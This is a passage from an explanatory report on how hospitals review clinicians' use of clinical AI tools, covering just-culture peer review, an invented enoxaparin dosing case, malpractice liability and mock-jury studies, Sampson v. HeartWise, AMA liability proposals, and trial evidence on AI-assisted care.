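- **Error.** A doctor means to reject a suggested dose and clicks the wrong button, or misreads one date on a day when she has checked all the others.
- **Risky habit.** She accepts the suggestions without checking the patient's results, because they have always been right and the ward is busy. She does not see the danger, or thinks the saving in time justifies it.
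- **Recklessness.** She knows that the software gives dangerous doses to patients with kidney failure, knows that this patient has it, and accepts the dose anyway.

Automation bias can fall under more than one grade. Nobody chooses to find a confidently worded recommendation persuasive, so a doctor who examines the evidence and is still misled has made an error. If she never examines the evidence, she has a habit that she can change. The committee can often tell which is the case by looking at her other cases.

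The hospital may also have encouraged the habit, for example by praising doctors who clear their alerts fastest. If everyone on the ward has the habit, retraining one person will achieve little.

Good Samaritan Hospital's policy applies just culture by sorting cases into four levels. Level 0 is appropriate care, level 1 is simple errors, level 2 is clinical issues that may need education or coaching, and level 3 is serious concerns about gross negligence, general incompetence or intent to provide substandard care. These levels fit AI cases imperfectly. Level 1 includes both one-off slips and drift into bad practice, which need different responses. Level 3 groups doctors who are unable to do better with those who don't care.

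HortySpringer (2021) advises against using any numerical scores. The firm's lawyers say reviewers spend too much effort choosing the number, a number cannot capture a complicated case, and physicians inflate scores because they dislike calling a colleague's care inappropriate. The first two objections apply strongly to AI cases, where a single number would hide how much of the problem lay in the software. A short written explanation of both findings would be more useful to the practitioner and to whoever repairs the tool.

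### Matching the response to the finding

| Finding | Response | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate care | No action | The committee closes the case and tells the practitioner. |
| Isolated error | Education | A colleague goes through the case with her and shows her which data the tool uses. |
| Risky habit | Education and focused review | A colleague checks her next 20 orders of the same kind. |
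| Risky habit with one particular tool | Limits on AI use | She records her own answer before the tool displays its suggestion. |
| Fault in the tool or the way the hospital set it up | Referral to the AI governance group | The group restricts, repairs or withdraws the tool. |
| Fault that could affect other hospitals | Report to a patient safety organisation | The hospital describes the event without identifying anyone. |
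| Recklessness or serious incompetence | Formal action | The medical executive committee investigates, and she can request a hearing before serious measures become final. |

The responses aimed at the system can accompany any of the others, including no action against the practitioner.

Limits on AI use are the least familiar of these measures, and a committee should use them carefully. If a tool prevents more errors than it causes, forbidding one doctor to use it could make her patients less safe. Asking her to record her own answer before she consults the tool is less drastic, but there is little evidence in medicine that this prevents over-reliance. If she cannot do a procedure without the tool, a ban could also count as restricting her privileges, and the hospital would then have to consider the rules on hearings and federal reporting. At Good Samaritan Hospital, a focused review that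 limits a practitioner's practice needs her agreement. If she refuses, the matter goes to the medical executive committee.

Patient safety organisations are federally listed bodies that collect confidential reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest them as one channel for sharing AI safety events, along with the FDA's channels if the tool is a regulated device. Near misses deserve particular attention because staff probably seldom report them. In medicine they are usually more common than injuries, but of 266 FDA reports on devices with machine learning that Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention, 16 per cent described harm and only 4 per cent near misses.

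Formal action should be rare, and the hospital should keep it separate from routine review. Donaldson, a HortySpringer lawyer, recommends giving the medical executive committee only anonymous, aggregate reports on routine cases. If members have heard about a doctor's mistakes for months, the doctor can argue that they prejudged the formal case.

### Missing reasons and poor reasons

Suppose a hospital requires doctors to record why they override a sepsis alert. If a doctor records nothing, a clerk could establish from the chart that she broke an administrative rule. If she records a bad reason, she has complied with the rule, but her clinical judgement is in doubt and only another clinician can assess it.

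HortySpringer made the same distinction for ordinary clinical protocols in its 2021 advice. If doctors must either follow a protocol or document why they did not, the firm accepts automatic loss of privileges for those who do neither, because the test is objective. If leaders think a documented reason is poor, the matter belongs in peer review.

The distinction applies well to AI, but the automatic penalty does not. If a tool raises 30 alerts in a shift, nearly every doctor will leave some notes out, and a hospital that enforced the rule strictly could lose half its staff. Reminders and a form that takes seconds to complete are more proportionate. Automatic penalties might be justified for someone who refuses to document anything after several warnings.

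A missing note is also weak evidence that a doctor didn't consider an alert. A doctor may have dismissed a sepsis alert without writing a note because the patient was shivering after an anaesthetic, which the anaesthetic chart confirms. The committee should report separately that her judgement was sound and that her record was poor. Another doctor may write "clinically not septic" after every alert. His records are complete, but a reviewer would have to check the patients' charts to find out whether the phrase was ever true.

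### One case: a blood thinner and an old kidney result

An invented case shows how these steps work together. An 80-year-old man weighing 72 kilograms is admitted to hospital with a blood clot in his leg. A hospitalist, a doctor who looks after inpatients, opens an AI dosing tool and accepts its suggestion of enoxaparin, a blood thinner that the kidneys clear. Two days later the patient bleeds from the bowel and needs a transfusion, but he recovers.

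The dose depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A standard formula for men estimates how fast the kidneys clear it, in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For this patient, clearance is 60 divided by his creatinine. Three weeks earlier his creatinine was 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, which gives a clearance of 60. On the morning of his admission it was 2.4, which gives a clearance of 25. The usual treatment dose of enoxaparin is 1 milligram per kilogram twice a day, reduced to once a day if clearance is below 30. The tool used the old result and suggested 72 milligrams twice a day, double the correct daily dose.

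A pharmacist reports the case, and the quality nurse saves the screen, the software version and the logs. These records show that the new result had been in the chart for two hours when the hospitalist placed the order. The tool displayed the old value with its date beside it, and she accepted the dose after six seconds without opening the laboratory results. An informatics specialist finds that the tool reads results only from the main laboratory, and the new one came from an analyser in the emergency department. The pharmacist who approved the order had seen the same old value, so the second check relied on the same outdated data as the first.

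The hospitalist tells the committee that she assumed the tool always used the latest result. The training had not covered this. A reviewer looks at 20 of her earlier orders for blood thinners and finds that in only six did she check the date of the kidney result or open a newer one. Five colleagues then review the case without knowing its outcome. Four notice the old date and look up the new result.

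The committee finds that she had a risky habit of prescribing this drug without checking that the kidney result was current, although the check is a basic step and the date was visible. She was not reckless, because she did not know that the tool could miss a result. The committee arranges coaching and a focused review of her next 20 orders for blood thinners. It also finds a problem with the system, because neither the tool nor the pharmacist's screen had data from the emergency department. The AI governance group switches off the kidney-based suggestions until someone connects the missing data.

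The committee can judge whether she made a proper check even though it cannot be sure that the dose caused the bleeding, because enoxaparin sometimes causes bleeding at the correct dose. If the patient had not bled, the finding would be the same, though the case would probably never have reached the committee. If she had made the check in 19 of the 20 earlier orders, the committee would call this an isolated error, and coaching would be enough.

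Now suppose the hospitalist saw a normal creatinine value in a tool that the hospital had approved, and the screen didn't show that the value was three weeks old. Most of the five colleagues would then accept the dose too. Her earlier orders would also be less worrying, because reading a displayed value would have seemed like a check. The committee would probably find her care appropriate and focus its system finding on the display. The answer would change again if the patient had passed almost no urine since the day before, because the hospitalist would then have had her own reason to doubt a normal result.

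Suppose instead that the date was visible but the hospital required doctors to use the tool. If she could edit the order freely, the finding of a risky habit stands, because she had to open the tool but did not have to accept its dose. The hospital's share of the responsibility grows, because it decided that every patient on a blood thinner would be exposed to the fault. The committee can also hardly forbid her to use a tool that the hospital makes compulsory. The finding against her would soften only if the hospital also made the dose hard to change, for example by requiring approval from a specialist who took an hour to answer.

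Finally, suppose reviewers find that five other doctors accepted old results in the previous two months. That would suggest that colleagues spotting the date in a quiet room is a poor guide to what doctors notice on the ward. Singling out the hospitalist would be hard to justify, and training the whole group would make more sense than a focused review of one member. The urgent task is to find any current inpatients whose doses depend on old results. The governance group should also count how often doctors caught the tool using an old result, because missing five out of ten would be far worse than missing five out of 500.

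If all five cases were the hospitalist's own, they would strengthen the finding against her and justify a longer focused review. If the pharmacy had also warned her after the second case, and she had understood the warning but kept accepting doses without looking at the dates, the committee could reasonably call her conduct reckless and refer her for formal action.

### Should override rates count in ongoing review?

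There appears to be no published evidence that the rate at which an individual doctor overrides software recommendations identifies unsafe care. Hospitals may want to add this rate to ongoing review because software can easily record it. Good Samaritan Hospital's list of possible data already includes patterns of drug use and significant departures from established practice, and the override rate could fit under either heading.

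A doctor's override rate does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose two doctors each receive 200 AI recommendations, of which ten are wrong. One doctor rejects only those ten. The other accepts all ten and rejects ten that were right. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, although the first has made no mistakes and the second has made 20.

The two measures from the experiments, errors caught and correct outputs overturned, would be more informative. But someone would have to review charts to establish which outputs were wrong, and each doctor would have few cases to count. If a doctor caught six of the ten errors she met in a year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from about 26 to 88 per cent. Doctors with unusual patients would also meet more errors than their colleagues, because the tool is less likely to suit those patients.

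A doctor's workload can also distort the override rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that people accept fewer alerts as the notifications repeat, so the doctors who receive the most alerts may have high override rates. Their suggested indicators include overrides, verification time and agreement with wrong advice, but they use these to assess how a workflow is functioning. They propose responding by redesigning the workflow, clarifying roles or adjusting the alerts.

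*NAIL-G*, a 2026 framework for nursing, suggests measuring the percentage of AI recommendations that staff independently verify, with a record of each check. This is closer to what hospitals want to know, but staff could easily satisfy it by ticking a box. Similarly, a doctor who knew that her override rate counted could reject a few trivial suggestions to look careful.

Hospitals have more to gain from tracking overrides by tool and by department, because the numbers are larger and a sudden change may reveal a faulty update. They could also let doctors see their own figures privately. An extreme individual rate, such as no overrides in 500 recommendations from a tool known to be wrong 5 per cent of the time, is a good reason to read a sample of that doctor's charts. It should not automatically start a focused review, because the tool may perform very well in that doctor's clinic.

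## How does fear of liability affect whether practitioners follow AI?

A hospital policy that reserves a decision for the clinician makes the clinician the obvious person to blame if the decision turns out badly. If a doctor withholds antibiotics because a sepsis score is low, the hospital and the vendor can both cite the policy as evidence that the choice was hers. This is one way a clinician becomes the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned about.

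Malpractice insurance usually covers the damages, but doctors still have reason to fear lawsuits, which can take years. Hospitals will also see any payment made on a doctor's behalf when they check the National Practitioner Data Bank.

Fear of a lawsuit could make practitioners rely on AI too much or too little. They might follow a warning they doubt, or order a scan the patient doesn't need, because ignoring the warning would look bad in court. They might also avoid the software altogether so that they can't be blamed for ignoring its warnings. Practitioners who are more afraid that a jury would accuse them of letting a computer do their job might reject good advice. An American Medical Association brief on state policy raises the question of liability both for using AI and for not using it.

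### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

The most direct evidence about blame comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, two groups of 652 and 682 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found.

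2 Minute Medicine (2025) reports that 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 56.3 per cent when the radiologist had not used AI and 50.0 per cent when AI had missed the bleed too. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 78.7 per cent when AI had flagged the cancer and about 64 or 65 per cent in each of the other two versions.

Bernstein concludes in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. But a radiologist cannot count on being blamed less when AI misses the same thing. Participants were not significantly more lenient in either of the study's two cases when AI had also missed the abnormality than when there was no AI.

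Information about the AI's error rates changed these judgements. Of the participants who learned the system's false omission rate, which is the proportion of its "normal" results that are wrong, only 34.0 per cent sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 56.4 per cent in the lung cancer case. AuntMinnie reports that error rates also softened judgements of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. That makes sense, because a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right if most of the system's flags are false alarms, and jurors cannot tell whether they are from one patient's case.

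Bernstein and other researchers published a second experiment, with 282 participants, in Nature Health in March 2026. Penn State describes the case used in the experiment: a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had correctly identified as abnormal, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the damage happened because the patient seemed to be having a stroke and received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse.

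Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist breached his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when he read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how he worked. They may have taken the second reading as a sign of care or of how hard the bleed was to see.

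A hospital could have the radiologist read each scan twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. This would take time, and although it could make the radiologist look more careful to a jury, the experiment does not show that it would catch more bleeds.

### What the experiments leave out

The differences between versions of a case are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are not estimates of a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. 2 Minute Medicine notes that participants received fewer details than real jurors would. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses for each side and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims end before a jury reaches a verdict.

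The experiments also cover only cases in which the radiologist missed an abnormality. None involved a doctor who followed a false alarm from AI and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment, so the experiments cannshow whether jurors blame doctors more for overriding AI or for following it. The radiologist was the defendant, so they also don't show how jurors would have divided the blame between him, the hospital and the vendor.

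Most importantly, these studies measure how laypeople assign blame, not how doctors behave. A doctor will change her decisions only if she expects to be blamed. Some evidence suggests that doctors do worry about this. In a survey by the American Medical Association (2026), clear rules on liability ranked highest among the regulatory measures that physicians considered essential for trusting and adopting AI. The association also told the federal government in 2025 that concern about liability was making physicians hesitate.

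But 81 per cent of the physicians in the 2026 survey already used AI, so fear of liability has not prevented widespread adoption. They most commonly used it to summarise medical research and write clinical notes, which seldom produces a recorded recommendation that a lawyer could compare with the doctor's decision. Fear of liability may be limiting the uses that do, such as diagnostic advice, but cost, poor integration with hospital software, or doubts about accuracy could also explain why those uses are less common.

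The jury results also do not make avoiding AI a good legal strategy. Suppose that radiologists working without AI would miss 100 brain bleeds, that every miss leads to a lawsuit, and that AI would flag 80 of the 100. Suppose also that the percentages from the first experiment were the radiologists' chances of losing. They would lose about 56 cases without AI. With AI, they would lose half of the 20 cases in which the AI also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent of the cases in which they dismissed a correct flag. They would therefore lose fewer cases with AI as long as they accepted at least 17 of the 80 correct flags. This calculation leaves out false alarms, but a radiologist who takes an accurate system seriously would probably face less legal risk with it than without it.

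### How blame can distort a sound decision

A simple calculation shows how fear could change what a doctor does with a flag. Suppose that software reports a possible bleed, and the doctor has to decide whether to order a further scan. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, M the harm to the patient from missing a real bleed, and F the harm from following up a false alarm. The patient is better off with the further scan if

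p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a bleed is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, the doctor should follow up any flag with more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Suppose she expects to be sued if she ignores a correct flag, and so treats a missed bleed as twice as bad as it is for the patient. Her threshold falls to about 2.6 per cent. She will also order scans for patients whose chance of a bleed is between 2.6 and 5 per cent, although on average those scans do more harm than good.

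A practitioner who fears criticism for following the software needs more certainty before acting on a flag. If she counts an unnecessary scan as twice as bad as she otherwise would, she will follow up a flag only when its chance of being right exceeds 9.5 per cent, and she will dismiss some flags that she should have checked.

If she doubles both harms, the threshold returns to 5 per cent. So equal pressure on both sides need not distort her choice, though it may give her a reason to avoid the software or the patient.

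### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

A software company can try to protect itself with a contract that reserves medical decisions for doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a contract in its 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia). The software compared test results with set screening protocols, so it was much simpler than current AI systems, but the question of who is responsible for a misleading result is similar.

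Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the data.

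The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told her son in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

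His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on her negligence claim against HeartWise, and no justice dissented from that part of the decision. The court gave several reasons:

1. The licensing agreement made HeartWise responsible for supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report. The clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The errors that the widow alleged, such as misreading the heart tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, fell within the doctors' responsibilities.
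2. HeartWise could have been responsible for entering data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols, but she had not alleged either mistake or produced evidence of one.
3. She had not alleged that HeartWise designed the programme negligently, and her experts did not say so. Her cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties, and criticised the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it.
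4. Her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, overstates the licensing agreement's role by saying that the developer escaped liability because the agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement helped to define HeartWise's responsibilities, but the court accepted that a serious mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. If the widow had shown that the software wrongly labelled an abnormal measurement as normal, the company might have been liable despite the agreement.

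HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its advertising, which the court revived because there was evidence that Sampson had relied partly on the company's website when he chose the clinic. HeartWise claimed in a brochure that its assessment saved patients months of searching for the right diagnosis of conditions such as heart disease. The court did not decide whether the company's claims were false or had caused Sampson's death. But a vendor takes a risk if it tells doctors that its product is only a screening aid while telling patients that it will find what is wrong with them.

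The negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors also went back to the trial court, because these defendants had never asked that court to dismiss those claims. The Supreme Court did not find that the doctors had been negligent, so the case does not establish that doctors are liable whenever they accept a misleading result from software.

### The AMA's proposals and the replies

The AMA wants legislators to move liability away from physicians and towards the organisations that build and choose AI systems. Its governance framework of 13 October 2026 tied accountability to control and knowledge of the risks, and an issue brief later that month applied similar ideas to liability. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities.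 The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover another's legal losses. A hospital that agrees to indemnify a vendor may have to pay for harm caused by the vendor's faulty software, even though only the vendor could have fixed the fault.

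On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, adopted a policy that goes further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. Under the policy, if a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable.

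According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use an AI product as intended when it still injures a patient. If an organisation requires the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error, the policy would make hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

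An earlier AMA principle, quoted in Nashville Medical News, took the same position on compulsory tools, assigning "all applicable liability" to whoever requires the use of AI. It also required developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Both rules assign responsibility to the party that has control.

The proposed protections for physicians would remove much of the pressure to follow AI defensively, but without limits they would also remove a reason to be careful. A doctor who dismisses every sepsis alert could be protected for declining to follow recommendations, and one who accepts every dose without checking the patient's kidney results could claim that she used the tool as intended. A law could exclude both by protecting only reasonable decisions, but malpractice law already requires doctors to act reasonably. The new protection would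 then mainly confirm that neither following nor rejecting AI is negligent in itself, which would still be useful if doctors currently believe otherwise.

Protecting only one choice would be worse, because if the law protected physicians who reject AI advice but not those who follow it, a doctor in doubt would be safest rejecting it, however accurate the system was. Immunity may also make it difficult for patients to recover damages. If the doctor is immune and the vendor can show that its product was not defective, a patient may get nothing for an injury that both might have prevented.

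Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because flaws in "black box" systems can be hard for hospitals to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions concern regulation and do not directly address the AMA's proposals on liability.

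In Medical Brief, an author of a report on AI in health care says that the parties to a lawsuit may blame one another and may already have reallocated liability by contract. His co-author Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford's law school, believes courts can resolve these questions. But she expects inconsistent decisions at first, and says the uncertainty raises costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI.

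### What can a hospital's own rules change?

A hospital's policy cannot determine whom a patient may sue or what a jury may conclude, and it does not bind the state board that licenses doctors. The hospital also keeps its own legal duties, including the duty to choose practitioners carefully. A policy statement such as "the clinician is solely responsible for all decisions" therefore does little to protect the hospital from a claim that it bought an unsafe system, though it may still frighten the clinician.

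The hospital has much more control over its internal rules and its contracts. It can promise not to discipline a doctor merely for disagreeing with software. It can refuse to indemnify a vendor for product defects, and it can check that its malpractice insurance covers doctors who use the tools it has approved. It can also demand information about how a product works and performs. The American Medical Association warns in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that physicians who rely on AI without such information from the developer probably face a greater risk of liability.

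Measuring an AI system's errors could help doctors as well as patients. In the mock-jury experiment, error rates made jurors more sympathetic to the radiologist. A hospital that regularly counts how many of its AI's flags are false alarms could give a doctor similar evidence to use in her defence. Who collects the figures matters, because a count that exists only in peer review records may be confidential even when it would help her.

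A hospital that requires doctors to use an AI tool could accept responsibility for faults they could not reasonably have detected, and give them a quick way to depart from the tool's recommendations. Doctors may also be able to point out problems before the hospital requires the tool. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 85 per cent of physicians wanted a say in decisions to adopt AI.

California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will limit how much hospitals can pressure doctors to follow AI. A hospital that punished doctors for overriding a tool too often would have trouble showing that it had complied.

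Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. If it does, a hospital's assurance that a tool is optional may no longer protect a doctor who refuses to use it.

### Would peer review make the distortion worse?

Peer review could easily add to the pressure because it affects a doctor's privileges and reputation within the hospital. Read literally, the 2024 Mondaq article suggests that a committee should investigate only reliance on AI. Doctors could then face review for an unnecessary scan or treatment prompted by AI, but not for wrongly overriding it. In the calculation above, that raises the threshold for following up a flag, so doctors would dismiss more warnings that deserved attention.

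A peer review committee that investigated only overrides would instead teach doctors to accept doubtful AI recommendations. If jurors do judge doctors more harshly for missing what AI found, this kind of review would add to the pressure doctors already face to follow AI.

A committee would do better to apply the same standard to doctors who follow AI and doctors who override it than to offset the pressure from lawsuits by being stricter about over-reliance. To offset that pressure, it would need to know how strongly each doctor fears a lawsuit, which nobody has measured. It would also be unfair to punish one doctor more severely to correct her colleagues' incentives.

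A committee that applies equal standards will still give cases unequal attention if they reach it unevenly. It will almost certainly learn of a patient who dies after a doctor dismisses a correct warning, but probably not of a hundred patients who have unnecessary scans because their doctors were afraid to dismiss a false alarm. Together, those hundred patients may suffer more harm. Random sampling of AI outputs could also reveal these cases if reviewers asked doctors which recommendations they would have rejected if they had not feared blame.

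## How can a hospital weigh these limits against the benefits of AI?

A rule that reserves decisions for clinicians is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it causes. To judge this, a hospital needs to know how much the AI improves care, how many errors a human reviewer would correct or introduce, and how much time and delay the review would add. Researchers have run several large trials of AI as an aid to clinicians, but very few that measured patient outcomes when AI decided alone.

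### Breast screening

Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported screening or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

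In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. ecancer's *AI-supported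 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

The evidence on detection is firmer. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, adds that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. The panel doubts that this explains the result, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would have been better proof.

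A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI as an aid and as a substitute for the second reader on most scans. It did not test software that reads scans alone. US hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading for AI to replace.

### Language models in outpatient clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and red interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but can keep the original decision.

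In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits.

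Patients did not clearly benefit from the AI. In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 38 per cent of patients answered the call. Visits also took longer with AI, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors, selected the physicians who judged the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. A hospital should want confirmation from people with less interest in the result. A randomised trial led by researchers outside Penda has since provided some.

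In that trial, the Kenyan one mentioned earlier, AI did not significantly reduce treatment failure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with AI, but this was uncertain, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A larger benefit for patients now looks unlikely in clinics like these, although the notes were again better with AI.

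The clinicians often failed to use good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians responded poorly to sound advice in at least 634. Penda had already met this problem in the 2025 study, where clinicians who could see the red alerts at first left nearly as many unresolved as those who couldn't. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20 per cent in this group, compared with 40 per cent in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Most of the reduction in treatment errors came after this campaign. The campaign would have been dangerous if the alerts had often been wrong.

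A study in Nigeria gives a reason to distrust improvements that appear only in patient notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments, and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

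The model made about 3.75 recommendations per patient, and they were about as likely to move testing and prescribing towards the physician's choices as away from them. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations and did little better than chance at picking the helpful ones. These workers had less training than hospital doctors, and the working paper has not gone through journal review. But the result weakens the main finding from Penda, because the judges there also saw only the notes.

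### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

The table sets these trials beside two experiments described earlier that also tested AI by itself.

| Study | Comparison | Evidence from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | AI with one or two radiologists, against two radiologists | Patients | More cancers detected; interval cancers no more than 18% higher |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians with and without AI | Notes and patients' reports | Fewer errors in the notes; no clear difference for patients |
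| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians with and without AI | Patients | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Health workers before and after AI advice | Plans for real patients | Little or no improvement, according to physicians who examined them |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians alone, with AI, and AI alone | Written cases | Scores of 74%, 76% and 92% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians alone, with AI, and AI alone | Written questions | 70.8%, 82.6% and 87.5% correct |

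AI alone did best in both experiments that tested it, but both used written cases in which someone had already gathered the facts. These results support letting AI decide alone only on tasks where it receives similarly complete information. The insulin trial described earlier comes closer to testing real autonomy, but it covered only one drug and one disease.

The models in all these studies are old by now. Newer ones would probably give better advice, but clinicians might still ignore it.

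### When does human review reduce errors?

A reviewer removes some of the AI's errors and adds some of her own. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o.

Review therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions if the reviewer catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct outputs. These figures are illustrative, and a real reviewer could do much better or worse.

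| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 9.6 | About 30 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 9.8 | About 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 9.9 | About 15 |

The break-even error rate is o ÷ (c + o), which is just under 2 per cent here. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, reviewing every case increases the number of errors.

The dermatology experiment with CORA shows that review can also fail when the AI is wrong fairly often. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight. Physicians who reviewed its answers made more errors than CORA did, but fewer than they had made alone. On those questions, a hospital would have made the fewest errors by accepting CORA's answers, more by requiring physicians to review them, and the most by banning the tool.

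A hospital that measures a reviewer's catch rate once should not assume the rate will stay the same. When a vendor improves its software, the obvious errors may disappear first, and the remaining errors could be the ones people find hardest to notice.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. At an AI error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer in the table catches five errors and adds about ten, so her work still benefits patients if the errors she catches are more than twice as harmful as those she adds. It is not always obvious which errors are worse. If software wrongly renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, the patient may bleed to death, but a doctor who wrongly stops the drug may cause a stroke.

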